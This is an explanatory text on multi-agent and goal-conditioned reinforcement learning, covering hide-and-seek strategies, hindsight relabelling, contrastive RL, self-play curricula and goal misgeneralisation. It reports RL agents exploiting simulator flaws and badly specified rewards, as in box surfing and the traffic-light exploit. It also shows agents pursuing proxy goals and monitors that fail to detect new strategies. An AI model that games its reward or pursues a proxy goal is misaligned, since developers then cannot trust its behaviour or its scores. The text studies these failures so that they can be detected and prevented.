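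To find out what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. For comparison, they trained one set of agents from scratch and another that had previously earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the agents trained from scratch and the novelty-seeking agents at three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. In the last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as the agents trained from scratch but learned slightly more slowly, even though they had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games.

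Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the building skill was so entangled with the rest of the network that further training could not easily reuse it. They also reset the network's final layer before each test, which may explain some of the lost skill. Either way, a developer who sees an agent build shelters in one game can't assume it will do so in another.

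### Simulated wrestlers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained four-legged and humanoid agents to compete at sumo wrestling and three other games. A wrestler received a reward of 1,000 for knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, and the loser lost 1,000. In a draw, both lost 1,000. An untrained humanoid can't stand, so for the first 10–15% of training the agents also received rewards for simpler things, such as staying upright and keeping near the centre of the ring, which were gradually reduced to zero.

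The humanoids were therefore rewarded directly for standing up, but their fighting techniques emerged from competition. In one run, the humanoids adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Agents that kept the extra rewards throughout training learned only to stand and move to the centre, and lost to those that had trained mainly to win.

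Some of the wrestlers' skill did transfer. The researchers exposed a wrestler to simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and counted the steps before it fell or left the ring, up to 500. In the weakest wind it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind the averages were 123 and 95. The comparison favours the wrestler, because the walker had never been pushed. Balance may have transferred better than knowing where to put a box because it is useful in far more situations.

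The choice of opponents also mattered. Humanoids that trained only against the latest opponent won 25% of their games against agents from the other training schemes and lost 53%. Those that faced random opponents from the more recent half of training won 63% and lost 17%. Training against the latest opponent isn't always worse. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents trained against their newest copy won 43.5% of games against a scripted player called Smart, compared with 40.6% for agents trained against earlier copies. But the training runs were short, and the paper suggests that varied opponents might help more in longer ones.

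### Three kinds of surprise

A surprising strategy may be a legitimate one that the designers missed. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line. According to Silver, some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

Other surprising strategies exploit flaws in the simulator. Baker and colleagues reported several, and the technology site Packt Hub describes some of OpenAI's examples. Some hiders abused the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area. Some seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI's post about the project, *Emergent tool use*, describes such exploits as quite common.

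A strategy may also work only against one particular opponent. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents trained against each other in a competitive game. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of test games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the training statistics did not show the collapse.

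By the end of training, each agent in *Territory Paint Wars* had probably stopped finding improvements against the other but was still easy for other opponents to beat. *Territory Paint Wars* describes the final pair of policies as a Nash equilibrium, but in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy that breaks even with its partner would not lose to a random opponent on average.

A video often won't show whether a strategy depends on its particular opponents or on a flaw in the simulator, but two experiments can help. The developer can test the strategy against strong opponents from separate training runs, and can test it against the original opponents after removing the suspected flaw from the simulator.

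| | New strong opponents | Flaw removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate strategy** | Still pays | Still pays |
| **Simulator exploit** | Still pays | Stops paying |
| **Habit specific to one opponent** | Stops paying | Still pays |

The new opponents must be good enough to make the strategy necessary. Locking the ramps is useless against seekers that have never learned to use them, so a test against weak seekers would wrongly make it look like a bad strategy. Skilled seekers from another training run would probably use ramps too, so locking the ramps would help the hiders against them.

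Changing the simulator can also mislead, because a network may fail simply because the new physics is unfamiliar. The developer should therefore let it train further in the corrected simulator. A legitimate strategy should then recover, but one that depended on the flaw will no longer work. For box surfing, the correction would be to stop agents from pushing themselves along when they are off the ground. If nobody knows where the flaw is, running the policy in a different physics engine or on a real robot may reveal it. If the flaw is in the reward, as with the traffic-light exploit in self-play driving, the developer should change the reward instead.

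Whether a rule of the simulator counts as a flaw depends on what the simulator is for, so no experiment can settle it. Box surfing would be a good tactic in a video game whose designers liked it, but a serious problem in a simulator for training warehouse robots, because a real robot can't move a box by standing on it and pushing itself forward.

*AI Finds A Way* classifies its 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour in a related way, separating new discoveries from gamed rewards and broken constraints. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were interesting, so the collection can't show how often each kind occurs.

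### What could anyone have predicted?

Because the hide-and-seek agents had opposed rewards, a careful observer could have predicted before the first game that any successful strategy would create pressure for a counter-strategy. Predicting the counter-strategy itself is much harder, and even the people who built the arena did not foresee box surfing.

In a variant where the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers were able to move, and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had again predicted wrongly, expecting the hiders to build a large fort around the food. In another variant, food kept reappearing at random places within a central square. The hiders built a fort around the whole square when its sides were a sixth or a fifth as long as the arena's. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the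 food and built a small shelter for themselves.

The timing was just as hard to foresee. The seekers took about 75 million games to find a way past the shelters, and the hiders needed only 10 million more to counter the ramps. Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after that. A developer who stopped watching after 300 million games could easily have concluded that the agents would develop no new strategies. In the food-protection game, the hiders learned to trap the seekers after about 70 billion steps of experience. Removing a penalty for hiders who stood close to the walls halved the number of steps needed, and extending the penalty to the whole game doubled it.

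Seeing one run of an experiment helps somewhat in predicting the next. Baker and colleagues found the order of the stages fairly robust as long as they randomised the arena, so someone who had seen one run could have predicted much of another. But Bansal and colleagues often saw somewhat different behaviour when they changed only the random seed.

In some contests, the general direction may be easier to predict than the details. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model wrote successive programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. The first had to beat an initial program, and further rounds continued the arms race. The programs tended to converge on a single general-purpose behaviour. A forecaster might have guessed that specialised tricks would give way to all-round competence, but not what the winning program would look like.

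### Forecasting and detecting new strategies

A few recent studies try to do better than guessing. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, predict one feature of behaviour before training starts: whether two agents will divide a job between them or each do all of it. They tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare soup. For each subtask $i$, let $f_i$ be its share of the total work, and let $s_i$ be 2 if both cooks can do it at the same time and 1 if they can't. The speed-up from having both cooks make whole soups in parallel is

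$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

If nothing obstructs the cooks, $S$ is 2. If half the work has to go through a single narrow passage, $S$ is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. The lower $S$ is, the more the cooks should gain from specialising, for example with one fetching onions while the other serves.

The researchers then trained agents and scored their specialisation from 0 (both cooks do the same mix of actions) to 1 (no overlap). In the first experiment, the predicted speed-up had a moderate negative correlation with specialisation, as expected. In the second, which controlled for the number of possible situations in the game, the prediction was highly accurate. In the third, agents in larger environments tended to specialise even when working in parallel would have been faster, so training doesn't always produce the more efficient arrangement that the formula identifies.

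Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study changes of strategy during training. Their theory concerns an idealised learner that weighs a policy's performance against its complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of games seen, $G$ is the policy's shortfall from the best possible return ("regret" in this theory), and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Suppose a simple policy has $G = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, and a perfect but complex one has $G = 0$ and $\lambda = 12$. Learning favours the simple policy until $0.1n$ exceeds $10 \ln n$, at about 650 games, and then favours the complex one. The theory therefore predicts sudden moves from simple, mediocre policies to complex, better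 ones.

Elliott and colleagues tested this on a single agent looking for cheese in a grid. In about a third of the games the cheese was in the top-left corner, and otherwise it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed firmly for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Each time the agent's strategy changed, the shortfall dropped sharply and the estimated complexity jumped.

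These jumps could help a developer notice that a policy has changed in kind, but they don't show when the next change will come. To calculate that, the developer would need $G$ and $\lambda$ for a policy the agent has not found yet. Self-play makes this harder because $G$ depends on the opponents and changes as they learn.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 training steps before the reward visibly breaks. The most useful sign is a steady fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, from about 0.4 per token (a word or part of a word) towards less than 0.05. A developer can set these thresholds before training and stop a run that crosses them, but a new strategy that works well may not cross any of them.

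Hide-and-seek shows how easily a monitor could miss such a strategy. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Shelter building showed up clearly in these measurements, but box surfing only slightly increased box movement. The team had to choose what to measure, and nobody would have thought to count agents riding on boxes before seeing one do it. *Territory Paint Wars* recommends regular games against a fixed set of outside opponents, which don't require the developer to guess the strategy in advance. These tests would have revealed the collapse in that paper's game, but a rising score would not distinguish a clever new tactic from a simulator exploit.

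## How do agents learn to reach goals they are given?

In hide-and-seek, the opponents kept creating new problems for each other, and every game gave both teams a reward to learn from. An agent that has to reach a given goal may have no opponent, and it often earns a reward only when it gets there. If it never does, every attempt scores the same and training has nothing to reinforce, which is known as the sparse-reward problem. Researchers have tackled it by having agents learn from failed attempts and by giving them goals they can almost reach.

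### When the reward almost never comes

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of switches. Each episode begins with a random pattern and a random target. Each action flips one switch, and the agent loses a point at every step until the patterns match. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips switches at random will almost never receive any reward other than −1. A standard algorithm could solve the task with at most 13 switches.

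The obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal, works for the switches but failed on all three of the team's tasks for a simulated robot arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a distant target, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Rewards based on distance penalise an arm that clumsily moves the box the wrong way, and in some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried only simple reward formulas. More elaborate ones can work, but someone has to design them for each task.

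### One value function for every goal

Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind added the goal as an input, and called the result a universal value function approximator. The best possible value function satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_g + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a',g)\right]$$

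where $r_g$ is the reward when the goal is $g$, and $s'$ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Training pushes the network's estimates towards satisfying this equation.

When a warehouse robot uses one network for all its goals, practice at reaching one shelf can help it reach another, but only after it has reached at least one of its goals.

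### Turning a failure into a lesson

Hindsight experience replay uses the fact that an agent that misses its goal still arrives somewhere. Suppose a warehouse robot starts at shelf 10 and its goal is shelf 7. It moves one shelf per step and loses a point for each step that does not end at the goal. After four steps, it runs out of time at shelf 12. The training program stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once as if the goal had been shelf 12.

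| Step | Movement | Reward for goal A (shelf 7) | Reward for goal B (shelf 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 11 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 11 → 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 → 11 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 11 → 12 | −1 | 0 |

The rewards for goal A don't show which moves were better, but the rewards for goal B do. Without discounting, moving right from shelf 11 has a value of 0 for goal B, because the robot arrives. Moving right from shelf 10 has a value of −1. Moving left from shelf 11 has a value of −2, because the robot gets −1 for the move and ends up back at shelf 10. The network can therefore learn that right is better than left at shelf 11, and it won't repeat the detour even though the robot tried both moves.

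Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects only the robot's choices, not the result of each step in the aisle. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen.

The program can also pick goals from the middle of an episode. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on this method, defines the candidate goals at each step as everything the agent achieves from then until the episode ends. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by replaying each step with four or eight goals chosen at random from later in the same episode.

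With relabelling, the switch-flipping agent easily handled 50 switches, and the simulated arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly, though half the training episodes for lifting started with the box already in the gripper. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with small random errors in the observed positions.

But relabelling doesn't make the agent explore new places. A robot that only wanders between shelves 8 and 12 gets plenty of training data about reaching those shelves but none about reaching shelf 400. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the distance to the goal.

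Teams add another difficulty because, when the robot's teammates also receive the goal, a different goal would have changed their actions too. A record of the team reaching B while pursuing A may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the team pursues B.

### Learning which goals follow from which actions

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned relabelling into a complete learning method that needs no reward. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, adapted it for teams. Their version has two encoders, which are networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers. One encoder, $\phi$, takes an agent's observation and action, and the other, $\psi$, takes a goal. The critic, the part of the system that judges actions, scores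 them by how close the two lists are:

$$f(o,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(o,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$$

To train the critic, the program picks a moment from a stored episode and a goal that the team reached a random number of steps later. It mixes this goal with goals reached after other randomly chosen moments, and the critic is trained to identify which goal followed the chosen moment. Training moves the encoding of that moment closer to the encoding of the correct goal and further from those of the other goals.

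This teaches the critic how likely an action is to lead to a goal. Define the discounted probability of reaching $g$ as

$$\rho(g \mid o,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(g_t = g \mid o,a)$$

where $g_t$ is what the team has achieved $t$ steps later. Let $p(g)$ be how often $g$ turns up among the randomly drawn goals. In the simplest version of the training task, the critic sees one goal at a time and judges whether it is true or random, with both equally common. The best possible judge gives "true" a probability of $\rho/(\rho+p)$. The critic's score corresponds to a probability of $e^f/(1+e^f)$. The two are equal when

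$$e^{f(o,a,g)} = \frac{\rho(g \mid o,a)}{p(g)}$$

Suppose the discounted probability of reaching the loading dock is 6% after turning right at a junction and 1% after turning left, and the dock makes up 2% of the random goals. Dividing each probability by $p(g)$, which is 2%, gives an $e^f$ of 3 for right and 0.5 for left. Since $p(g)$ is the same for both, the action with the highest score is also the one most likely to lead to the goal.

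In the team version, $f$ is a negative distance, so $e^f$ is never above 1 and can match the ratio only up to a constant factor. The training task also differs slightly, because the critic has to pick the right goal for each action and the right action for each goal. If it only had to pick the right goal, it could raise every goal's score for a particular action by the same amount without changing which goal it picks, and this could distort the ranking of actions.

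The equation is exact only for a perfectly trained critic. The probability also describes behaviour in the stored episodes, which come from a mixture of past policies, so the critic learns what has tended to follow an action rather than what a skilled team could achieve after it. As the policy improves, the critic learns from better behaviour in newer episodes.

### Exploring towards a goal nobody has reached

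For a goal that no stored episode has reached, the critic's scores should be meaningless, so Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, expected the method to explore badly if they gave the agent only one difficult goal from the start. They tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. A random policy had never succeeded at any of them in hundreds of thousands of episodes.

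The agents first succeeded after about 3,200 to 15,900 attempts, depending on the task. By then, the arms had learned to move their hands around, then nudge objects, then pick them up. Agents that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people did worse. Strategies differed between training runs. To move a block between two bins, one agent flicked it over the wall and another lifted and gently dropped it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two encoders with a single network that took all the inputs together, this kind of exploration no longer worked well.

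### A team with one shared goal

Nimonkar and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in teams. In their method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), each agent acts on its own local observations, and all agents receive the same goal. They used simulated StarCraft battles in which the goal is to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. The critic learns from whatever total the team reaches, so a battle lost with 120 points of enemy health remaining still provides training data for reaching a total of 120.

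Agents trained with the comparison methods received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Independent PPO (IPPO) trains each agent on its own observations with a standard algorithm. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) also uses information about the whole battlefield during training. MASER and LAGMA are designed for tasks where rewards are rare and use earlier experience to guide agents towards intermediate goals. The table gives win rates in percent at the best point in training, averaged over five runs.

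| Battle | ICRL | IPPO | MAPPO | MASER | LAGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 94 | 0 | 36 | not tested | not tested |
| 8 marines against 8 | 84 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

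MAPPO's results in the smallest battle varied so much between runs that it probably learned the task in some runs and not at all in others. It did better in further battles with random positions and unit types than in most of the earlier ones. In these random battles, MAPPO won more often than ICRL with teams of five, but less often with teams of ten.

Nimonkar and colleagues followed how tactics developed in the battle with stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and zealots, which fight at close range. At first the agents fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy killed them. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies. By 2 million steps they had tried several other strategies but, the team reports, had not won once. At 4 million steps they were "kiting" (retreating while shooting) and concentrating their fire on one enemy, both common tactics among human players. By 8 million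 steps each unit type had specialised in fighting at its own range.

The claim that tactics came before the first win may be only partly true. In a separate comparison on the same battle, ICRL agents already won 8% of games on average after 1 million steps, and 18% after 4 million. Fleeing and standing still may well have come before any win, but the agents had probably won some games by the time they learned to kite.

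Relabelling alone does not explain the result. In that separate comparison, ICRL won 82% of games after 8 million steps, while a team version of hindsight experience replay won none. A version of the contrastive method with a single network instead of two encoders won 31%. MAPPO won no games with random noise added to its actions or network weights, or with a reward for varied actions.

Total enemy health falls gradually as the team does damage, so using it as the goal may give ICRL much of the information that the other methods lacked. To test this, Nimonkar and colleagues repeated the stalker and zealot battle with the agents' entire combined observations as the goal. They specified a state in which every enemy had zero health, and filled in all the other values from an earlier episode. ICRL did even better than before, so it didn't need total enemy health as the goal in this battle.

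### One agent per limb

Nimonkar and colleagues also split simulated robots into several agents, for example with one agent for each leg of a four-legged "ant". The agents shared the goal of reaching a position up to 10 metres away. The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent within half a metre of that position.

| Robot | ICRL, one agent per limb | Contrastive method, one agent for the whole body | IPPO, one agent per limb |
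|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 271 | 235 | 7 |
| Half-cheetah | 902 | 903 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Splitting control of the body among several agents made learning faster on two of the robots. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that this is because each agent has fewer possible policies to search through when it controls only its own joints. The ant's higher final score is weak evidence, because the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The humanoid almost never reached its goal.

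All these results come from simulation, and every agent on a team ran the same network. The win rates and limb results are therefore self-play scores with respect to teammates, and nobody measured how the agents would do with partners from another training run. In the StarCraft comparison, the other methods also trained without their usual rewards for damaging enemies and staying healthy. IPPO and MAPPO have done well on such battles with those rewards. The comparison shows that ICRL can learn from much less feedback, but not that it plays better than a well-tuned method with a detailed reward, which Nimonkar and colleagues don't claim.

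### Why the exploration has a direction

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the single-agent case. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the policy maximises a hidden reward, which is the similarity between the encodings of the states it visits and that of the goal. Before the agent reaches the goal, training lowers this similarity for states it has already visited, so the agent heads for places it hasn't tried.

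In this version, every encoding is a vector of length 1. Before training, nearly all states' vectors point in roughly the same direction as the goal's. The component they share doesn't help tell states apart, but it takes up most of each vector's length. If it has length 0.9, only $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ is left for the differences between states. Training the critic to tell visited states apart shrinks their shared component, so their vectors stop resembling the goal's. Unvisited states' vectors still resemble it, so the agent is drawn to those states. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal appears in the training data, and the vectors of states on the way there become similar to the goal's again.

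The explanation does not depend on neural networks. Bastankhah and colleagues stored a vector for each state in a table and trained the agent on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Frequently visited states became less similar to the goal before the first successes and more similar afterwards. When they replaced the vectors with a separate similarity number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

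They also changed the encodings directly. In a four-room maze, they gave one patch of floor the same encoding as the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite encoding, the agent avoided that room and found another route. A developer could use this to keep an agent out of dangerous areas. But the detours also show that the agent pursues whatever is encoded like the goal, which may not be what its developer intended.

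The proof that visited states lose their similarity assumes that the goal's encoding stays fixed while the agent explores a region that doesn't contain the goal. In practice, the agent doesn't always explore thoroughly. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal and got stuck. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism drives exploration in their teams of agents, but the experiments that changed the encodings involved only one agent.

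### One agent sets the goals for another

A developer can also let self-play supply the goals. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or start from the same place and repeat it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are

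$$R_B = -t_B, \qquad R_A = \max(0,\, t_B - t_A)$$

If Bob fails, $t_B$ is the time left after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If Alice sets a task in 5 steps and Bob completes it in 8, Alice earns 3. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is 45 and Alice earns 40. But if Alice takes 30 steps to set a task that Bob fails, $t_B$ is 20 and Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best by setting the quickest tasks that Bob can't yet do, and has to find new ones as Bob improves.

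Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, Bob can take the fastest route between any two states once neither agent can improve alone. If Bob were slower than necessary on some task, Alice could earn a reward by setting it. The argument assumes a finite, predictable environment and doesn't show that training will reach this equilibrium. In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back because it never set long journeys. A trained Alice moved on to harder tasks, and Bob eventually did as well as an agent given a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions.

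In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used the method to train a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects around a table, and Bob had to recreate the final arrangement. Alice earned 1 point for any valid goal and 5 more if Bob failed. Bob's goal was always achievable because Alice had just produced the arrangement with an identical arm. When Bob failed, it also trained on a recording of Alice's movements, with Alice's final arrangement as the goal.

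Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks into arrangements that the researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training. A larger version could also set a table and solve simple puzzles, including with unfamiliar objects. Placing objects on the table at random would rarely have produced goals such as a block held in the air. Plappert and colleagues did not test the policy on a real robot.

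### Training on millions of tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) varied the worlds and the other players as well as the goals. Its simulator, XLand, generates three-dimensional landscapes and builds goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple pyramid or standing near a yellow sphere. It can express hide-and-seek by giving one player the goal of seeing another, whose goal is not to be seen. The training program selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million tasks.

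The agents earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the team had kept out of training. But an agent can earn some reward without playing well, and the test tasks were new combinations of the same kinds of objects and relations used in training.

XLand's successor, AdA, had to discover the rules. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team added hidden rules, such as one that turned two objects into a third when they touched. AdA had several attempts at each task and a memory of the earlier ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it experimented, remembered what had worked and improved about as quickly as human players, without any change to its network's weights.

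In 2025, DeepMind's SIMA 2, which is built on the company's Gemini language model, applied a similar idea to commercial video games and computer-generated worlds. It first learned from human demonstrations, then practised on tasks that Gemini proposed, and Gemini also estimated how well it had done. This removes the need to write a reward for each task, but a task that a language model proposes may be impossible, unlike the goals that Alice sets for Bob.

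## Will an agent keep to its goal when conditions change?

An agent that reaches its goal in every training episode may have learned that goal, or it may have learned a different one that leads to the same behaviour during training, as policy D did in the invented town. Since the same behaviour earns the same reward, we can't tell from the reward which goal the agent learned.

### Two goals that fit the same evidence

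*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that a reader can check by hand. An assistant books flights for Alice. It scores each flight with one weight per unit of price, one per stop and one for flying at night, and looks for weights that fit her past bookings. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit her bookings equally well. The first three rows show one of these bookings, and the last two show an invented later choice.

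| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, price 7 (Alice's booking) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Later: non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Later: non-stop, night, price 8 | −11 | 10 |

Alice had always picked the only non-stop flight on offer, so a large penalty for stops was enough to explain her bookings. When two flights are non-stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight.

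In reinforcement learning, if pursuing goal A or goal B leads to the same actions in every training situation, both earn the same rewards, so the rewards can't be used to distinguish between them. More training in the same situations doesn't change this. Which goal the agent learns depends on the network, the learning algorithm and chance. The agent may learn a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect this when the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

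### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

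The problem would not have been apparent from the success rate alone. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50% by running into it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and their agent's score hardly changed.

"Go to the end of the level" could mean moving right or reaching the wall, for example. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which the agent had learned. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different proxies for getting the coin.

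A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and Shah and colleagues found that it was enough to spread the coins over the last fifth of the level. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location. A developer therefore can't treat 2% as a general rule, and has to know which feature to vary.

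### Following the wrong partner

The misleading cue in CoinRun was a place, but Shah and colleagues also describe a case where it was another player. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. A scripted expert that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and disappeared at random moments so that the agent had to remember the route.

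The agent came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a study of how agents can learn by watching others. To learn this skill, it needed, among other things, an expert that was sometimes present and sometimes absent, and a built-in bias towards paying attention to that expert. The agent got no reward for following the expert, but learned to do so because the expert was always right.

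Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. In 100 test runs with five spheres each, the agent kept following it and on average did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent observed its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But training had never required it to stop following a partner that led it to the wrong spheres.

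In self-play, an agent can also learn to follow copies of itself instead of its goal. Suppose twenty warehouse robots run the same network, and on each shift they all receive the same loading dock number as their goal. Early in training the robots wander, so following another robot is useless. Once most of them can find the dock, following the robot in front works as well as using the dock number. As the robots improve, the two rules lead to different places less often. If one robot is later sent to a different dock, or ends up behind a forklift with a human driver, it may follow the vehicle in front and ignore its own goal.

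The presence of opponents can also be a cue. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. During 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters and didn't do this. The experimenters changed only the length of the game between training and testing, and the agent itself brought about the other change by destroying the monsters.

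### Three ways to fail

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with two other failures:

- **Incompetence:** When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.
- **A badly specified goal:** The goal that Nimonkar and colleagues set for their StarCraft teams, zero enemy health, did not mention the team's own units. A team that sacrificed all but one of its soldiers to win would reach this goal perfectly, even if its commander wanted them back alive.
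- **Goal misgeneralisation:** The sphere agent skilfully followed the anti-expert, although its reward had always been for visiting the spheres in the right order.

The StarCraft example is hypothetical, but the traffic-light exploit in self-play driving is a real case of a badly specified reward. A developer can tell the three apart by checking whether the agent still acts purposefully and how well it does on the stated goal.

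| Failure | Purposeful behaviour? | Score on the stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | No | Low |
| Badly specified goal | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low |

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of purposefulness. It compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that a "device" $d$ was following a fixed rule without any goal:

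$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight of each possibility. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that paths to the goal's old position came from an agent, and about 7% for mostly random paths. The sums are too large to compute in complex environments, and Langosco and colleagues note that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into this framework.

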